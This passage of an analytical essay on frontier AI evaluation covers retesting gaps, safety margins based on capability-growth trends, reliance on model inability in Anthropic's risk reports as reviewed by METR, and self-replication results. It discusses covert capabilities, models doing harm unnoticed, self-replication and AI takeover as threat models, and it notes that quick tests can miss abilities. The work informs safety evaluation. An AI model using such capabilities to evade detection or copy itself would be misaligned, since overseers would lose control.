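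Retesting is a weak point. Developers must do a full assessment before they put a model on the market, but between full assessments they can run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, which don't have to follow the code's detailed rules for evaluations. A later checkpoint could gain the missing link and still fail a quick test. Poor results on the quick tests are supposed to lead to deeper ones, but this works only if the quick tests can detect the change.

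Developers' practices vary. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These measures help a model that needs more time or another try, but they don't supply a missing link or train the model to combine steps. Developers also leave a margin by acting early, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities.

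A developer could base its safety margin on the pace of progress. Suppose it considers an agent dangerous once its 50% time horizon reaches 60 hours, and it needs six months to prepare safeguards. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so the developer should start preparing at about 19 hours. If better elicitation could double the horizon, it should start at about 9 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, the same allowances would give about 17 hours. The calculation assumes that time horizon is a good measure of danger and that the trend continues, but it shows that a once generous margin can become too small when progress speeds up.

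### How much can rest on inability

Safety conclusions can depend on a model's failures. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's case that misaligned behaviour by its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

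If a model is considered low-risk mainly because it is unable to do harm, a gain in ability removes that reason, and the safeguards may not be strong enough to keep the risk low. The first claim in the argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that they could change suddenly with scale.

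Mythos 5, one of the models in that report, shows how hard it is to establish that a model can't do something. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended project, focus on the wrong measures of success. An experienced researcher might be able to correct both mistakes, so the mistakes are better evidence of what the model can do alone than of what it can do with guidance.

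Anthropic had even less evidence for its February 2026 report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

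METR accepted it because of what happened later. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. Months of public use provide useful evidence about a released model, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model.

The margin also seems to be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the company's July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it hard to set a confident limit on the risk of humans losing control of AI, even for the next few months.

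### The cost of assuming that every gap will close

Treating every model that passes the parts of a harmful task as if it could do the whole would make the end-to-end test pointless, because no result could change the decision. It would also restrict far too many models, because the parts are often ordinary skills that almost any useful agent has, such as opening a cloud account, copying large files or installing software.

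Some gaps protect people while they last. In the wet-lab trial, AI models that beat experts on written tests did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now, although it won't last forever. Restrictions can also do harm, for instance if they keep a model from helping with medical research. The EU code endorses both precaution and proportionality, and encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities.

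Self-replication shows how hard it is to predict when such a gap will close. In Air's experiment, Claude Opus 4 rarely got a working copy running, but Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did. If a developer had assumed at Opus 4's release that the gap was about to close, it would have been too cautious about Opus 4, but about right in planning a safeguard that takes nine months to build.

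Good elicitation reduces the need for such assumptions because it makes failure more informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could do a harmful task with modest help. If a quick test misses the ability in 80% of the models that have it, a failure lowers that chance only to 44%. If careful elicitation misses it in 10%, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. An evaluator who expects the gap to close regardless of the test result would learn nothing from either test.

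A failure counts as evidence that a model can't do a task only if the developer decided beforehand how much help the test would include. The developer might allow 100 combined examples and $10,000 of computing if the attackers it worries about could obtain that much. If the model still fails, the developer can treat it as unable to do the task until circumstances change. The EU code already requires developers to state when their justification would stop holding, so they could list a new checkpoint, a large fall in the price of computing, or a public scaffold that supplies the connection the model failed to make.
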